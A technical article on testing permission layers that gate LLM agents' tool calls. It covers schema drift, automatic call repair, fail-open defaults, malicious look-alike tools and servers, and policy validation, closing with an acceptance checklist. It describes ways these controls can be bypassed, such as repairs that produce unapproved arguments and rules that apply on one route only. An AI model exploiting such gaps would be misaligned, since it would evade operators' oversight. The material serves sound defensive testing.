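Specific error messages can recover much of the work that interface changes would otherwise stop. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested this by renaming arguments, adding outdated examples to descriptions and offering extra tools with similar descriptions. These changes did not affect what the tools do. Their program, SchemaShield-Lite, checks each call against the tool's current schema. If the call is invalid, the program prompts the model for a corrected one, giving it the task, a short description of the tool, the failed call and a list of the call's errors.

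This raised the share of correct calls by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 0.717 to 0.813 on 300 tasks based on conversations, and from 0.580 to 0.805 on 200 single requests. It corrected 19 of the 22 calls in the first set that had been right before the tools changed and wrong afterwards, and 33 of 45 such calls in the second. None of the calls that had been right both before and after the change became wrong.

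A second attempt alone would not have done this. In separate runs, the researchers compared less informative ways of asking again:

| What the model received | Conversation tasks | Single requests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 0.713 | 0.590 |
| The same prompt again | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Notice that the call was invalid, with a list of tool names | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| The specific errors and the failed call | 0.813 | 0.795 |

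The gain depends on the model. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name, and the program recovered only 1 of the 11 calls lost to the changes. GPT-4o-mini had lost little accuracy, and its gain from 0.840 to 0.860 could be chance. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these, so they may need repairs less often. Repairs also take time. In one run with Qwen3.5-9B, each took 13 seconds, or about 3.5 seconds per task averaged over all tasks.

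SchemaShield-Lite validates calls against the current schema, which would be a mistake in a permission layer. After change B, the error message would lead the agent to replace `public` with `visibility`, an argument nobody has approved. Correcting the call to fit the approved schema could also go wrong, because the new server may ignore `public`. The layer should offer a correction only while the server's definition still matches the approved one, or when the call is safe under both definitions. Otherwise it should suspend the tool and report the suspension in the refusal.

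Extra tools lowered accuracy the most in the study. On the conversation tasks, adding one similar tool lowered it by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for outdated examples and 0.7 for schema changes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that automatic repair could also hide an attack that adds a malicious tool, because the repair might produce a valid call to it. A permission layer can prevent this by letting the model choose only among approved tools when it corrects a call.

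### Repairs that pass the check and are still wrong

A repaired call can fit the schema and still do the wrong thing. For example, a repair could fill a missing `recipient` with the address of the wrong person named Ana, and the schema check would no longer catch the error. Across all the conversation tasks, 22 of the 85 wrong calls already fitted the schema, so SchemaShield-Lite never tried to repair them.

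*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of error gets past a test. The researchers studied repairs to short programs after 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. After one such change, a label that used to print as `Priority.HIGH` prints as `3`, with no error. Each repair was chosen from prepared code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and compare it with hidden requirements. Tests on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note for the change, reduced this to 6.5%, and the tests still rejected only 1% of correct repairs.

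The unusual input was less effective against one model when the models wrote whole programs. The table shows the share of wrong programs that passed the tests, counting only those programs that ran without an error on typical inputs.

| Model that wrote the program | Typical inputs only | With one unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

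GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but almost half of the wrong ones passed even the stricter test. So a more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be the hardest to find.

These percentages are for repairs to code rather than tool calls, so they don't carry over to a permission layer. The closest parallel is a repair to the policy itself, such as the faulty `some address` rule that somebody might write after change C. That rule would pass a test with Ana alone. The release note mentions lists, which suggests testing with both Ana and Sam, and that would expose the mistake.

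The layer should rerun the whole check on a corrected call. It can let the model fix the format of a page size without further confirmation. If the correction supplies or changes an authority-bearing value, such as a recipient, the layer should confirm that value against the user's request or hold the call for a person to review. A limit of one or two corrections per call keeps the agent from trying values until one passes.

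The layer should also log every successful repair along with the original call. Otherwise the agent keeps working, and the operator may not learn for months that a tool has changed. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) gives the same advice for internet protocols, where software that recovers from errors automatically also needs an automatic way to report them.

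## Testing that the layer fails closed

Anyone deciding whether to accept a permission layer needs to see that it refuses the right calls and still allows ordinary ones. A layer that refuses everything would pass any test that checks only for refusals, so each test also needs a control call, which is legitimate and should succeed under the same conditions.

The tester needs a server they can change at will, which records every call without carrying it out. A second recorder goes between the permission layer and the policy engine. Shaw (2026) used this setup in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* to test Oathpost, a permission layer that Shaw also built. Oathpost can check a call in a wrapper inside the agent's code, at a gateway in front of an MCP server, in a network proxy, or in a coding agent's hook. All four consult the same policy service.

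In one test, Shaw made the gateway, proxy and hook drop a call's arguments before consulting the policy service. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same because the policy didn't depend on the missing arguments. In those cases the fault was visible only in the recorded request. A tester who checked only the decisions would have accepted a layer that would fail as soon as someone wrote a rule about one of those arguments.

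### Changing the approved schema

The tester makes one change at a time to every argument of every approved schema, including nested arguments. The table shows the expected results for `share_file` before and after the layer fetches the new definition. "Ask" means the layer requests a new approval.

| Change to the tool | Test call | Before the fetch | After the fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Share a file with Ana | Allow | Allow |
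| Add `notify_url` | Set it to an outside address | Refuse | Refuse and ask |
| Drop `public` | Leave it out | Allow, sending `"public": false` | Suspend the tool |
| Rename `public` to `visibility` | Set `visibility` to `anyone` | Refuse | Suspend the tool |
| Let `recipient` be a list | Send Ana and Sam | Refuse | Refuse and ask |
| Add `anyone` to the allowed values of `visibility` | Set it to `anyone` | Refuse | Refuse and ask |
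| Change the default of `public` from false to true | Leave it out | Allow, sending `"public": false` | Ask |
| Give `file_id` a maximum length | Share a file with Ana | Allow | Allow or ask |

To test a change to allowed values, the tester starts with a version of the tool whose only approved values are `private` and `team`. To test a change of default, the tester starts with an approved version that declares a default of false.

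After the owner drops `public`, the layer still allows calls until it fetches the new definition, so the tester should also measure how long the layer takes to detect a change. The last row checks whether the layer is needlessly strict, and the right result depends on the layer's rule for keeping approvals.

A person should write down the expected decisions before running the test. If those decisions come from the layer's own comparison code, the test will repeat that code's mistakes, as happened in Ameur and colleagues' audit. Shaw found a similar weakness in Oathpost, which runs two policy engines and refuses to decide if they disagree about which rules a call breaks. When Shaw put small faults into code that the engines share, five faults changed both engines' results in the same way, and only the expected results written in advance exposed them.

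Single changes don't cover releases that alter several things at once. Liu and colleagues' eleven mutation operators are a good source of realistic combinations.

### Unknown fields and unusual values

Next, the tester keeps the schema fixed and varies the call. They add a field with a random name at the top level, inside a nested object and inside a list. They also send calls with `Public` capitalized, and with `public` twice with different values. The layer should refuse each call, and the server should record nothing.

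Unusual values need tests too. Oathpost's original 186 test cases found no fault. Shaw then generated 1,360 more, using values that different programs often interpret differently, such as numbers written as text, look-alike letters and deeply nested objects. These exposed a fault in the hook, which ran its own check before contacting the policy service. That check failed on one unusual kind of value, so the policy service never received the call.

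The hook refused the call in a session set to fail closed, but in one set to fail open it returned no verdict, so the coding agent's ordinary permission rules applied. Oathpost fails open by default, even for agents whose policy is in enforcement mode. Testers should therefore use the operator's production settings and pay particular attention to any check that runs before the policy engine.

A rule may also work on one route and have no effect on another. In Oathpost, a rule that limits where data may go doesn't apply to a request with no destination, and the MCP gateway adds a destination only if the operator has configured it to. Without that configuration, the policy service allows the call. The tester should check that each important rule blocks at least one call on every route. In Shaw's tests, 77% of the usable cases could not reach the hook, mostly because of how the test software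 was set up, and Shaw correctly counted them as untested.

### Breaking the policy engine

The tester then breaks the policy engine in three ways while calls are arriving:

- **Stop it.** The layer should refuse every call it can't evaluate. If it keeps a local copy of the policy, calls may continue until the copy reaches its maximum age.
- **Slow it down** until replies take longer than the layer's time limit. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of faults in agent systems, uses delays of about 15 seconds for tools.
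- **Corrupt its replies.** The tester sends an empty reply, half a JSON object, an unknown verdict, a refusal with a success status, and an "allow" that reports a skipped rule. The layer should refuse the call in every case.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents MCP-Injector, a program that simulates server-side faults by adding errors and delays, dropping messages and altering data at the MCP interface. A tester needs a similar program in front of the policy engine.

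After each fault, the tester restores the engine and confirms that the control call works again. The log should distinguish refusals caused by the fault from ordinary ones. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway makes this distinction in at least one case. According to Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, the caller gets an internal server error if the gateway lacks permission to consult its policy engine, while a policy refusal has its own message.

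An engine can also return a well-formed reply that is wrong. *When Agentic Executions Fail* includes a fault in which a check records a pass for a request that violates the policy. A layer with a single engine can't detect such errors at runtime, so the tests have to catch them beforehand.

A tester can check whether the tests catch mistakes by putting small ones into the policy, such as changing `==` to `!=` or deleting a condition, and running the tests again. If every test still passes, either the tests have a gap or the edit made no difference. Shaw tried 343 small changes to Oathpost's engines and their shared code. The engines disagreed on at least one case for 66% of the changes, while 25% of the changes passed every test, including some that had no effect on behaviour.

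### Changing the server, and updating a tool while a call waits

To test server identity, the tester points the approved server's name to a different address, then adds a second server that also offers `share_file`. For a local server, they change the command that launches it. The layer should refuse calls to the new server until somebody approves it.

To test pending calls, the tester can copy the experiment in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, which used an invented tool with two versions and a separate recorder for each version's effect. The tester lets the model write a call, holds it for approval, installs the second version and then approves the call. The recorders show which version's effect occurred. The layer passes if it stops the call and neither recorder receives anything, as happened under a strict setting in two of the study's control runs.

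The tester should repeat this with different changes during the wait:

- If the schema changes, the layer should refuse the call or ask again.
- If only the server's code changes, as in Change D, the server should receive `"public": false` and keep the file private.
- If somebody withdraws the permission, the layer should refuse the call.
- If nothing changes, the call should run exactly once.

The tester should run the schema test both with and without a change notice from the server, because the layer may not receive one.

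### Checking the policy against the current schema

A policy can have errors that no call has revealed. It may contain a rule for a field that no longer exists, or lack a rule for an authority-bearing argument. A tester can find both kinds of error with Cedar's validator.

The operator's Cedar rule against public links can test `context.input.public` directly, or it can first use `context.input has public` to check that the field is present.

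From the errors and warnings listed in Cedar's validation guide, the tester should expect these findings:

| Schema given to the validator | Rule without the `has` test | Rule with the `has` test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Error: unsafe access to an optional field | None |
| After Change B | Error: `public` does not exist | Warning: the rule can never apply |
| `public` becomes an optional string | Error: unsafe access to an optional field | Warning: the comparison is always false |

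The rule with the `has` test is better, but after either change it produces only a warning. An automated build therefore has to stop on warnings as well as errors, or it would let through a prohibition that no longer takes effect.

The validator doesn't report arguments that no rule mentions, but a tester can find them by deleting one argument from a copy of the current schema and running the validator again. If it reports nothing new, probably no rule depends on that argument. The validator may also report nothing new if a rule only tests whether the argument is absent, so a person should confirm the result.

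For the original `share_file`, deleting `recipient` or `public` produces a finding, but deleting `file_id` doesn't. The operator's two rules let the agent share any file it can name, as long as the recipient is in the right domain. The operator may be content with that but should record the decision. After Change A, the same check picks out `notify_url`. The check should cover every argument that the operator hasn't marked as harmless, since Ameur and colleagues treat unlabelled arguments as authority-bearing.

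A rule may mention an argument without restricting it properly, so the tester should also send a clearly unacceptable value for each authority-bearing argument in an otherwise permitted call and confirm that the layer refuses the call.

Amazon's AgentCore generates the Cedar schema from the gateway's list of MCP tools, and policies must validate against it, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. But the operator can turn off this protection with the setting `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, which appears in a command for adding a policy in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. The tester should check this setting first. Cedar does not validate policies when it evaluates a request, so the tester should then change a tool after its policy is in place and see whether anything validates the policy again.

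A related tool, Cedar Analysis, can compare the old and new versions of an edited policy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which a policy permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. An edit then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 units. The policy now permits a discount on 73 limited-edition units, so the analysis reports it as more permissive, although the added condition makes it look stricter.

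Validation assumes that calls match the schema, so the layer still has to check each call's arguments. Cerbos, another policy engine, can check a request's attributes against a schema when the request arrives (*Attribute schema*).

### Sending unknown fields on purpose

A check that rejects unknown fields could stop working after an update without anyone noticing, because agents rarely send such fields. TLS servers, by contrast, must ignore options they don't recognise so that browsers can introduce new ones. A server that wrongly rejects unknown options works normally until a new option appears, and by then many servers may have the same fault.

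*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020, RFC 8701) reserves a set of meaningless values, and clients include some of them at random in ordinary connections. A server that can't tolerate unknown values then fails immediately, before the mistake spreads. GREASE also tests refusal, because a client must end the connection if a server selects one of these values.

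When testing that a permission layer fails closed, the expected result is always refusal. A test agent regularly calls `share_file` with an extra field and raises an alarm if the call goes through. Everything else in the call has to be valid and permitted. Otherwise the layer may refuse it for another reason, which wouldn't show that it catches the extra field. The layer should log the extra field as the reason for refusal. The call should also use a dummy file and a recipient inside the company, in case the layer allows it.

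Two of Benjamin's precautions also apply here. Field names should be random, so that nobody can make the test pass by blocking one particular name. They should also stay fixed for a period, such as one release of the layer, so that failures are repeatable. If a gateway runs as several copies, each copy needs the test, since the fault may be in only one of them.

### From logging to enforcement

Tests with invented calls can't show how much real work a layer will interrupt. Gupta proposes starting with recorded calls from real use, with private data removed and independent reviewers deciding which calls are safe. The operator replays these through the layer, then introduces it in stages:

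1. **Log only,** as in ToolContractGate's shadow mode, with existing permission checks still on.
2. **Enforce for high-harm tools,** such as those that send, share, delete or pay. A wrongly permitted call costs most here, and the small number of tools keeps early mistakes manageable.
3. **Enforce for all tools.**

Three figures help the operator decide when to move on:

| Figure | How to measure it | Reason to wait |
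|---|---|---|
| Refusals of legitimate calls | A person reviews a sample of refusals | The same harmless call keeps failing |
| Time to re-approve a changed tool | Time from suspension to a decision | Work often waits longer than the operator can accept |
| Calls permitted without a matching rule | Compare calls the server executed with the layer's log | Any such call after enforcement begins |

While the layer only logs, it never refuses the agent, so the operator can't see what the agent would try after a refusal. The operator also can't measure re-approval time during that stage without sending people real approval requests. Turning on enforcement may not make a layer fail closed, as Oathpost's default shows, so the operator should repeat the fault tests after each change of mode.

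### What 3,000 passes prove

Suppose the layer makes a mistake on a fraction *p* of calls, and the tester runs *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect result is the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 tests the limit is about 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not prove that a treatment never causes the effect.

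The limit applies only to the kind of call the tester sampled. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups. If the 3,000 tests cover 30 tools equally, each tool gets 100 tests, and the limit for each is 3%. If a program always treats the same call the same way, sending that call 3,000 times counts as one test.

Oathpost's hook gave the right result on all 88 of the original cases that it could receive, which would put its failure rate below 3.4% for similar calls. Yet it failed every time on an unusual kind of value that those cases didn't include. An attacker would look for such a value, so the rule is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. If a test fails, the tester should add that case to the set, have the fault repaired and start the count again.

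### Acceptance checklist

The tester should reject the layer, or send it back for repair, if they make any of the observations in the last column.

| | Requirement | Observation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The layer refuses values that only a changed schema allows | The server receives a `notify_url` that nobody approved |
| 2 | It refuses calls with unknown fields | The server receives the field, or the rest of the call without it |
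| 3 | It controls missing authority-bearing arguments | A call arrives without `public`, and no record permits the omission |
| 4 | It refuses calls when the policy engine fails | A call runs without a valid decision |
| 5 | It ties each approval to one server | Another server with the same name receives a call |
| 6 | It checks a pending call again before sending it | A call runs on an old approval after the schema has changed |
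| 7 | Every rule fits the current schema | The validator reports an error or a warning |
| 8 | Rules cover every authority-bearing argument | An argument has no rule and no recorded reason for leaving it free |
| 9 | Every route applies the same policy | One route permits a call that another refuses |
| 10 | The log accounts for every call | The server executed a call that the log does not contain |
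| 11 | Ordinary work continues | A control call fails, or one changed tool stops the others |
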